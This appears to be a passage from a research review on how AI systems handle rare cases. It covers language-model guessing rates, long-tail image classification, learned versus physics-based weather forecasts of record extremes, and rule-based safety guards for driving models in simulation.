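The rate covers only questions that a model did not answer correctly. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in late October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

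Models that knew more did not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy on the same test. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, which is more right answers than Gemini but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

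Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes this habit to ordinary grading. If a wrong answer carries no penalty, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In medicine or driving, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one, the threshold should be higher.

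### Rare classes of images

A rare image class has more in common with the rest of the training data than a rare fact does. A network that has seen five pictures of a snow leopard can still use what it learned about fur, spots and cats from thousands of other pictures. The standard benchmark, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training pictures each. Its test set has the same number of pictures for every class.

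Resampling, the oldest remedy, shows the network pictures from rare classes more often. The smallest class in ImageNet-LT has only five pictures, and each must appear 256 times as often as a picture from the largest class to give every class equal weight. The network may then memorize those five pictures instead of learning what the class looks like.

Retraining only the last layer reduces this problem. Designers first train the whole network on the original, unbalanced data. They then freeze the earlier layers, which turn a picture into a description, and use balanced samples to retrain the last layer, which turns the description into a class. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2020) found in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* that this raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 pictures from 7.7% to 27.4%. Accuracy on classes with more than 100 pictures fell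 from 65.9% to 61.8%. The network's descriptions evidently contained more information about rare classes than its original last layer used.

Logit adjustment needs no retraining at all. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from its raw score, or logit:

adjusted score = raw score − log(class frequency).

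Suppose a common class makes up 99% of the training data and a rare class 1%, and the network gives a picture raw scores of 3 and 0. The adjusted scores are

common class: 3 − log 0.99 = 3.01

rare class: 0 − log 0.01 = 4.61,

so the rare class wins. The raw scores correspond to probabilities of 95.3% and 4.7%. Before seeing the picture, the network should have given the rare class only 1%, so the picture itself favors the rare class by almost 5 to 1. The adjustment removes the head start that the common class gets from its frequency.

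This causes many false alarms if the classes are as unbalanced in real use as in the training data. If the raw probabilities are accurate, choosing the rare class for pictures like this one is wrong about 20 times for every time it is right. That is worthwhile only if missing a rare case does more than 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. False alarms can be dangerous too, since an emergency system that brakes when no pedestrian is there can cause a crash. Balanced test sets hide this problem because they contain as many pictures of each rare class as of each common one.

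Some designs use several experts in place of one classifier. *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhang, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on ImageNet-LT.

| Method | Many pictures | Medium | Few pictures | All classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network | 68% | 42% | 14% | 48% |
| Frequency adjustment during training | 64% | 48% | 33% | 52% |
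| Several experts (RIDE) | 68% | 53% | 35% | 56% |
| Experts with different adjustments | 67% | 57% | 44% | 59% |

The frequency adjustment gained 19 points on the rarest classes and lost 4 on the most common, so the rarest classes gained about 23 points relative to the most common without any change in architecture. Compared with that adjusted network, RIDE's experts gained another 2 points on the rarest classes and 4 on the most common. The experts therefore mainly made up for the loss on common classes and added little that was specific to rare ones. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the experts' effect, because RIDE's training also takes class frequency into account. Giving each expert a different adjustment improved results on rare classes the most, which suggests that the two methods work best together.

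Pretraining affects accuracy on rare classes more than any of these methods. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) started from CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, changed only a small part of it, and adjusted for class frequency. Accuracy was about 80% on the common classes of ImageNet-LT and 72% on the rarest. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights hurt the rare classes. But most classes that are rare in ImageNet-LT are common on the web, so CLIP had probably seen many pictures of them. The result is therefore good evidence that broad pretraining can fill gaps in a small dataset, but much weaker evidence about objects that are rare everywhere.

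### Stored facts and derived combinations

On SCAN, the right rules were enough to handle new commands without further examples. But neither three years of better model designs nor much longer reasoning made a large difference on rare facts. The meaning of "jump twice" follows from its words and a rule, whereas nothing in Dante's name connects him to Florence. Feldman's theory of isolated types suggests that such a fact has to be stored or looked up. More varied training data helps with new combinations because it shows how the parts work, but it helps with an isolated fact only if it includes that fact.

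Many dangerous situations contain both problems. Suppose a patient takes two drugs that no training document mentions together. With 2,000 drugs there are 1,999,000 possible pairs, so this will be common. Yet many interactions follow from the properties of the individual drugs. If one drug completely blocks an enzyme that normally clears a fraction f of the other from the body, the patient's long-run exposure to the second drug rises by a factor of

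1 / (1 − f).

When f is 0.9, exposure rises tenfold. A system with this equation needs facts about 2,000 drugs instead of two million pairs, and it can warn about a pair that nobody has described.

The equation is useless without both facts. If a model recalls each fact 60% of the time, independently, it will recall both only 36% of the time. Retrieval can supply the missing facts if the system searches for each drug separately, since a search for the pair would find nothing. The equation also helps with retrieval, because it determines which facts to look up.

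Other interactions, such as an unexpected immune reaction, can't be predicted from what is known about either drug. Only a record of earlier cases can reveal them, and a rare pair may have no record. A system that treats an empty search as proof of safety makes the same mistake as a model that guesses. The distinction between facts that must be stored and facts that can be derived therefore applies to the parts of a case more than to the case as a whole.

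There is little direct evidence on mixed cases. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. The models may have lacked information about the diseases, or they may have had it but failed to connect it with the symptoms. Adding a description of each candidate disease to the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

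## Weather forecasts: physics-based and learned models on record-breaking events

Weather is a good test of built-in structure because physics-based and learned systems forecast the same dangerous events, and anyone can check their accuracy a few days later. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion step by step. A learned model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten days or more.

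The distinction between physics-based and learned models is not entirely clear-cut. Physics-based models use approximations for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as the convection inside a thunderstorm. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, so physics shapes their training data.

Learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on most standard scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that the learned model GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. Their review of 73 studies found less one-sided results for extreme weather. When the training data contain similar extremes, learned models mostly do better on temperature and the paths of tropical cyclones. Physics-based models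 tend to do better on the intensity of events, and results for heavy rain are mixed. For events more extreme than any in the training data, the evidence is narrower but favors physics-based models.

### Records missing from the training data

The most systematic study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

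They defined records separately for each calendar month and each of 244,450 grid cells on land. The heat record for cell s and month m is

r(s, m) = the highest temperature in cell s during month m, 1979–2017,

according to ERA5. Any higher reading in the test year counts as a record, so even a mild January afternoon can set one. Cold and wind records work the same way. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day, the heat records make up only about 0.09% of the year's temperature readings, too few to have much effect on an overall average.

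Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three learned models predicted wind better. On record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts only a few days ahead. The pattern was the same in 2018. Switching from GraphCast to HRES would therefore have made forecasts worse overall but better on records, which is a positive extra gain on rare cases.

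The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. The more a temperature exceeded the old maximum, the more they underestimated it. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. The learned models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so a second learned model would be a weak backup for the first.

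The number of records overstates the independent evidence, because one heat wave can break records in hundreds of neighboring cells. On the other hand, GraphCast did worse than HRES even though some of the "records" may not have been new to it, since the version tested on 2020 had trained on data through 2019.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when something extreme happened can reward bad forecasting. Suppose Monday's data imply a 90% chance of 30°C on Thursday and a 10% chance of 40°C. A forecaster who always predicts 40°C in this situation will be exactly right on every hot day, and 10 degrees too high on all the others. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error predicts

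0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31°C,

which is 9 degrees too low on every hot day. A study that scores only the hot days would rank the alarmist first. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues addressed it in three ways. They reported errors on all days alongside errors on records, which would expose a model that exaggerated everywhere. They also counted false alarms, using a scaled forecast:

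scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts.

Raising the gain makes a model predict more heat records, so it catches more real ones but also gives more false alarms. With the gain adjusted so that both models caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's warnings than of GraphCast's were correct. If GraphCast had only been a few degrees too low on every hot day, raising the gain would have fixed the problem.

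Their last check selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome. They kept only the cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data both predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors. Selecting by forecast avoids the dilemma, but it leaves far fewer cases and excludes every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

The error grew with the margin by which the record was broken, probably in part because the cases were selected by outcome. Any imperfect forecast will tend to be too low on cases chosen because they turned out very high. But the same selection applied to HRES, and its error grew much less with the margin.

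### Training without the strongest cyclones

HRES and GraphCast differ in many ways besides physics. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, changing only the training data, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

They trained FourCastNet, a learned model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version on an equally small dataset that kept the strong storms. They trained each version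 five times from different starting weights and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The version trained without strong storms mostly failed to predict pressures much below 980 hPa. The control did about as well as the version trained on everything, so the smaller dataset didn't cause this failure. When the version without strong storms started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control versions fell below 970 hPa, while those from the version without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. People relying on the latter forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

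Ordinary tests did not reveal this failure, because all three versions had similar accuracy on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones.

Sun and colleagues then removed strong storms from the training data one ocean basin at a time. A version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could still predict many of them, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. It matched the fully trained version on 3 of 13 western Pacific storms and was less accurate on the rest. The same transfer worked for the North Atlantic. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressures are just as low, because different physical processes drive them. Lower pressure comes with much stronger wind in a tropical cyclone, but the link is looser in storms at higher latitudes.

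They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of tropical cyclones, the gradient-wind balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the storm's center, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side balances it. Within about 200 kilometers of the center, the fully trained model violated this balance about as much as the version trained without strong storms, but it was the only one of the two that predicted Category 5 storms well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main cause of the failure, and that forcing a network to satisfy this balance might not fix it.

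### Moving a storm to a new place

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 mm of rain at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the peak around the city was 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the learned models' training data was 33 mm.

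GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, nevertheless predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from equally strong storms of the same type in other regions and applied that knowledge to Dubai, a process called translocation. Translocation is closer to compositional generalization than to extrapolation, because the kind of storm and the place are both familiar and only their combination is new.

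Researchers trained GraphCast further on data altered so that storms like Dubai's never produced more than 30 mm of rain elsewhere, but left the Dubai data unchanged. The model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global accuracy hardly changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm.

This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about storms elsewhere affects its forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data falsely showed that such storms stop at 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate might have learned that limit. The cyclone experiment doesn't have this problem, since it removed strong storms without adding false ones.

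GraphCast also underpredicted very heavy rain that was within its training range. Its training data included storms of this type with up to 126 mm in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts for five later storms with 90 to 100 mm peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The Dubai forecast therefore shows only that a learned model can predict a local record well if a similar event has happened elsewhere. It doesn't show an advantage over physics-based models, because ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the event well.

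Some of this ability to transfer may come from built-in structure. GraphCast uses the same weights in different regions, much as a convolutional network applies one filter across a whole image. Sun and colleagues list this as one possible mechanism but did not test it separately.

### Newer models and cyclone paths

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast. Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that represents the uncertainty. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these newer models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones.

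For each storm, researchers turned the positions predicted by an ensemble into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual path. The learned model FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast, another learned model, did better on 78%. On a broader score covering wind and pressure, both learned models had a larger advantage around cyclones, which are rare, than over the whole globe.

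But a cyclone's path is a poor test of extrapolation, because large-scale winds mostly determine where a storm goes, and those winds are usually ordinary even when the storm isn't. When the path itself is unusual, the learned models' advantage can disappear. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse than them on the few storms that turned suddenly. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark in which a physics-based ensemble beat the learned ensembles on paths.

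FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast period, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The learned models did reproduce the relationship between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis of the actual weather. FGN's training scored each variable separately and did not enforce this relationship, so a network can learn some physical regularities without anyone building them in.

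### How much of the gap is due to physics?

Zhang and colleagues attribute HRES's advantage on records to its physical equations, which remain valid when the weather goes beyond past observations. Their comparison alone can't establish this, because the systems also differ in training, grid resolution and the data used as ground truth.

The training objective is the most obvious alternative explanation. All three learned models were trained to make a single forecast with a small average error. As in the Thursday example, the best such forecast is an average of the possible outcomes, which is lower than the peak whenever the peak is uncertain. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found this smoothing in every learned model they examined in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of models from weather services around the world. By day ten, the forecasts had too little wind energy at scales below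 about 2,000 kilometers. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai show the effect on a single event. FuXi predicted about 25 mm of rain five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead, well above the local training maximum. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so rarity can't explain the difference.

Smoothing can't fully explain the learned models' errors. It gets worse as the future becomes less certain, so HRES's advantage should have grown with lead time, but it was largest for short forecasts. Missing training examples also matter, even when smoothing is held constant. In the cyclone experiment, every version of FourCastNet had the same training objective, but only the versions trained on strong storms could predict them well.

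The choice of reference data is a more serious problem for some of the results. HRES has a finer grid than ERA5, so it can show sharper peaks. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice and compared the learned models with ERA5, but HRES with ECMWF's own analysis. As a check, they compared HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with the same ECMWF analysis. HRES again performed better, but the switch in reference data considerably changed the number of records in 2020.

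| Type of record | According to ERA5 | According to ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 |

The actual weather was the same, so most of the additional wind records probably reflect the finer grid and may be a poor test of how well a model extrapolates. This check also favors HRES, because the analysis comes from the same forecasting system. The heat result is the most convincing, because the number of heat records hardly depends on which reference is used.

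ERA5 also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast produced storms about as weak as those in ERA5, even after further training on ECMWF's sharper analyses. The models' weak winds may therefore come partly from accurately reproducing flawed training data. Peaks can also remain too weak in newer ensemble models that aren't trained on squared error. None of these studies tested such models on the heat and cold records, which would be the most direct way to separate smoothing from a failure to extrapolate.

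### Hybrids and simulated extremes

If physical equations make the difference, adding them to a learned model should help. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for smaller processes, such as clouds. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ACE2, a fully learned model, on regional climate trends from 1981 to 2014.

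NeuralGCM's equations gave it no consistent advantage over ACE2. ACE2 better reproduced how warming varied with height outside the tropics. Both models matched the trend in each year's hottest day in western Europe, only NeuralGCM matched it in the American Midwest, and both underestimated the increase in the Southwest. These results are indirect evidence about record-breaking events because they measure trends over decades, not forecasts of single events. NeuralGCM also ran on a much coarser grid, which may have hidden some benefit of its physics.

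Another kind of hybrid keeps the whole physics-based model but uses spectral nudging to pull its large-scale patterns toward a learned forecast. The nudging mostly affects features larger than 2,000 to 2,500 kilometers, and the physics-based model computes the rest. In WP-MIP, the Canadian and British hybrids were about as accurate as ECMWF's leading physics-based model on a standard temperature measure. They also kept much more small-scale variation than the learned models that guided them. This approach makes sense for extremes because the learned model guides the large-scale patterns that determine a storm's path, while the physics-based model handles its local intensity. However, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues have yet to assess extremes. Messori and colleagues found that hybrids produced some of the largest and most consistent gains in the studies they reviewed, but they also count systems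 that only correct a physics-based forecast afterward as hybrids.

The other option is to add the missing examples to the training data. The cyclone experiment suggests that this can work, since including strong storms in FourCastNet's training data was enough for it to predict later ones. Physics-based models can simulate examples of events that have never happened.

Simulating rare events by brute force takes a lot of computation, because a once-in-10,000-years heat wave appears only about once in 10,000 simulated years. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced the computation by combining physics-based and learned models. They started 400 simulations with a simplified physics-based climate model. At intervals, a fast learned model estimated which simulations were heading toward a heat wave. The team copied those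 simulations, stopped the others, and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. The method gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, and for the rarest events it needed as little as about one-hundredth of the computation that brute force would.

The learned model alone got the frequency of heat waves wrong, even for those expected about once a decade. But it could rank the simulations well enough to guide the physics-based model. The results were compared with a very long run of the same climate model, so they don't show how often such heat waves occur in reality.

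In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from real storms instead. They made small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a forecast model turned it toward the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

Both papers suggest using such events as training data. The physics would then be in the training examples instead of the forecasting model, much as replay used a structured decoder to create missing combinations of animals and backgrounds. The forecasting model would also learn the simulator's mistakes. Lancelin and colleagues did not train a forecasting model on their simulated heat waves, so their results can't show whether doing so would close the gap on real record-breaking events.

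Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models side by side for now. Which forecast to act on also depends on the costs of missed events and false alarms. Messori and colleagues describe a study of temperature and wind extremes in which HRES correctly predicted more events and AIFS gave fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, and AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive.

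## Driving simulations: hand-written rules and learned planners in rare hazards

A bad driving decision changes what the car has to deal with next. If a car drifts half a meter to the left, its cameras record a slightly different view of the road, and small errors can add up until the car is in a position that the driving system's training data never covered. Researchers therefore test driving systems in closed-loop simulation. The simulator sends the system a scene, the system returns a command, and the simulator moves the car and the surrounding traffic before sending the next scene, often ten or twenty times a second. An open-loop test only compares the system's planned path with the path a human driver took.

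Simulation also lets researchers stage hazards that would be too dangerous on a real road, and give every system exactly the same ones.

### Matched routes with one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 routes in CARLA, an open driving simulator widely used in research. The routes average 219 meters and form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road, starting positions and traffic. One uses a standard CARLA situation, of the kind the models trained on, and the other changes one thing. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, a parked car stands at an odd angle, or a construction site has no warning sign. Developers are not allowed to train on the altered routes.

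The benchmark has 17 kinds of change. Some directly test compositional generalization. For example, standard CARLA data include construction sites and crossing pedestrians, but no pedestrian who crosses while the car is passing a construction site. Other changes introduce something completely new, such as a wall across the road with a picture of a road printed on it.

Fail2Drive uses two measures. The driving score is the progress a car makes along the route, reduced for every infraction, and the success rate is the share of routes it completes cleanly. Their harmonic mean,

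2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate),

stays close to the lower of the two. Results usually appear as relative changes, which *BLUE* (2026) writes as

100 × (unfamiliar score − familiar score) / familiar score.

SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, succeeded on 79.3% of familiar routes and 55.0% of unfamiliar ones, a relative drop of 30.6%. Across the seven learned models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average and the harmonic mean by 16.3%.

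The four strongest models' scores fell by 7.2% on average when they only had to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar object, but by 53.6% when the situation required unfamiliar behavior, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. All four fell from around 100 to 0 at the wall. One of them, TransFuser++, had the wall in its sensor data, because its lidar measures distances with laser pulses. PlanT 2.0 doesn't need sensors, because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. It handled construction sites perfectly but scored 0 when the testers removed the traffic cones. It had apparently learned to go around cones rather than around whatever blocks the lane.

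The 53.6% drop combines the effect of unfamiliarity with the effect of having a hazard, because the familiar routes matched to the wall, the blocked road and pedestrians walking in the lane contain no hazard. Pairs that swap one object for another, such as an animal for a pedestrian, isolate unfamiliarity better.

### A guard on the final command

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule layer to TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a learned driving model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. The layer acts only on the model's commands before they reach the car and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

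Each command has two numbers. One runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and the other sets the steering. Five hand-written rules can limit these numbers.

| Rule | Effect on the command |
|---|---|
| Collision on the planned path | Blocks the throttle, then brakes, if a solid object lies on the path the car intends to follow |
| Speed limit | Reduces the throttle or brakes gently above the urban limit |
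| Red light | Brakes to a stop if the car can no longer continue safely |
| Pedestrian right of way | Brakes early for a pedestrian in the car's path or about to enter it |
| Steering stability | Narrows the steering range as speed rises |

The collision rule is the most important for unfamiliar hazards. It considers only objects within a corridor around the planned path, so cars parked at the curb don't trigger it. One check combines the model's camera detections with speeds from the radar. A second uses radar alone and reacts to anything solid, so it can stop the car for a hay bale even if the model has never learned to recognize one.

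For an object that is standing still or moving in the same direction as the car, the rule requires a distance of at least

d = v² / 2a − w² / 2b + v × t,

where v is the car's speed, w the object's speed, a and b their braking rates, and t the delay before the brakes act. For an oncoming object, the requirement is

d = (v + w)² / 2a + (v + w) × t.

Suppose the car is traveling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. For a hay bale on the road, the required distance is 10² / 10 + 10 × 0.2 = 12 meters. For a vehicle ahead that is moving at 6 m/s and brakes equally hard, it falls to 8.4 meters. For a vehicle approaching at 5 m/s, it rises to 25.5 meters.

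The guard then turns distances into limits on the command. With a red light 8 meters away, the highest speed from which the same car could still stop is

√(2 × 5 × 8) = 8.9 m/s.

The car is going 1.1 m/s too fast. The rule divides this excess by a scaling constant. If the constant is 5 m/s, the throttle-and-brake number can be at most −0.21, so the car must brake with at least 21% of full force.

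Finally, the guard replaces the model's command with the nearest allowed one, measured by squared distance. If the model outputs 40% throttle and a slight left turn, the car brakes at 21% and still turns slightly left. Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so finding the nearest allowed command amounts to cutting each number back to its limit. A command that breaks no rule goes through unchanged.

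| Routes and system | Driving score | Success rate | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar, TFv6 alone | 90.2 | 93.3% | 91.7 |
| Familiar, with guard | 86.7 | 92.3% | 89.4 |
| Unfamiliar, TFv6 alone | 79.5 | 70.7% | 74.8 |
| Unfamiliar, with guard | 80.0 | 81.3% | 80.6 |

The harmonic mean rose by 5.8 points on unfamiliar routes and fell by 2.3 on familiar ones, so the extra gain on rare cases was

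5.8 − (−2.3) = 8.1 points.

The success rate rose 10.6 points on unfamiliar routes and fell 1.0 point on familiar ones, a difference of 11.6 points. The pattern also holds in relative terms, since failures on unfamiliar routes fell by more than a third, from 29.3% to 18.7%, while failures on familiar routes rose slightly.

Each figure comes from 300 runs (100 routes, each with three random seeds). The 1.0-point loss on familiar routes is about three runs and could be chance, whereas the gain on unfamiliar routes is about 32 runs. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took TFv6's unguarded scores from the public leaderboard instead of rerunning the model, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

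### What the guard costs

The guard can only slow the car or restrict its steering, so it reduces collisions but causes delays. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score on unfamiliar routes hardly changed, because it penalizes a stalled car much as it penalizes a crash.

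The guard did more harm on Bench2Drive, an older CARLA benchmark whose situations TFv6 knows well. The success rate there fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, which means about five times as many failures. If a fraction p of all routes contain unfamiliar hazards, the guard raises the overall success rate only if

10.6 × p > loss on familiar routes × (1 − p).

With the 1.0-point loss on Fail2Drive, p must be above about 9%, and with the 4.2-point loss on Bench2Drive, above about 28%. On real roads, unfamiliar hazards are much rarer than that, but familiar hazards are also less frequent than on these routes, so the guard would intervene less often.

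The guard removes collisions but adds delays. It might well be a bad idea judged by the average success rate, but that mostly reflects a weakness of this measure. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. The distinction is sensible, although a car that stops unexpectedly on a fast road is also a hazard.

The guard can't fix some failures. In one example, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard stopped the car and prevented a collision, but the run timed out because the guard can't find a better path than the one the model proposed. The guard also depends entirely on the model's perception and the radar, so if neither detects an obstacle, no rule applies.

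Engineers have long used similar arrangements. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller supervises a complex one and takes over when necessary. Shielding prevents a learning agent from choosing any action that would violate a formal safety specification, often while the agent is still training. The guard is a milder form of both, since it leaves the trained model in control and adjusts individual commands.

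Pal also documents how such a layer can be present in a system but have no effect. Pal's system combines a rule-based planner with a large vision-language model that chooses among paths the planner has already checked. If the model requests anything else, a veto is supposed to block the request unless physical calculations support it. In an audit of 36 simulated drives, the veto never triggered because other code converted every request into one of the checked paths before it reached the veto. The car also spent 23% of the time waiting for a plan to escape from a deadlock. A developer who counted only collisions could have wrongly credited the veto with making the car safer.

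### Rules written for the test

The Fail2Drive leaderboard seems to show an even stronger result for rules. PDM-Lite-F2D, a rule-based planner, and PlanT 2.0, a learned one, both read the simulator's true state, so differences in perception can't explain the gap between them. On unfamiliar routes, the rule-based planner's harmonic mean fell 1.8%, from 96.3 to 94.6, while the learned planner's fell 25%, from 86.4 to 64.8.

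But Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote PDM-Lite-F2D by extending an existing planner to solve the new scenarios, and they use it to check that each scenario has a solution. They therefore knew every hazard in the test, while PlanT 2.0 wasn't allowed to train on any of them. PDM-Lite-F2D's high score shows that explicit rules can solve these hazards without hurting performance on familiar routes. It doesn't measure how the rules would handle hazards the designers didn't foresee. A fairer comparison would use the planner as it was before the extension.

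The guard on TFv6 is better evidence in this respect because its rules come from general models of braking and steering. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also state that they did not tune the guard to the benchmark. But its radar-only detection targets the kind of unrecognized object that Fail2Drive introduces.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surrounds a learned driving model with hand-structured skills, such as merging or passing an obstacle, and a final safety filter. Adding it to a model called BridgeDrive raised the harmonic mean from 93.3 to 95.1 on familiar routes and from 78.3 to 91.4 on unfamiliar ones. The gain was 11.3 points larger on unfamiliar routes, but the team had already revised the skills using records of failures on Fail2Drive itself.

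Some of those revisions carried over to other roads. Huang and colleagues kept Longest6, a set of 36 routes, out of development. On these routes, a different driving model scored 25 alone, 44 with the version of ROSE-Drive from before the Fail2Drive revisions, and 52 with the version from after them. Longest6 doesn't separate rare hazards from ordinary ones, so these scores can't show whether the gain was larger for rare ones. AI coding agents analyzed the failures and wrote the revisions, so adding a rule for each known failure takes much less work, but someone still has to observe the failure first.

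Better training can close part of the gap without new rules. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a method in which a model practices driving and learns from the moments just before an expert would have had to take over. The model's success rate on unfamiliar routes was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's, while its results on familiar routes were only slightly better. It also learned to stop at a completely blocked road, although its training contained no such scene. The gain of about 8 points is not much smaller than the guard's 10.6, though the two methods started from different models. BridgeDrive without added rules scored 78.3, only 2.3 points behind the guarded TFv6.

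### Textbook planners on learned perception

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaces the learned planner entirely, whereas a rule layer leaves it in place. The study uses UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, and keeps its perception unchanged, including its forecasts of how other cars will move. It replaces UniAD's planner with each of sixteen textbook designs, which combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the motion along it.

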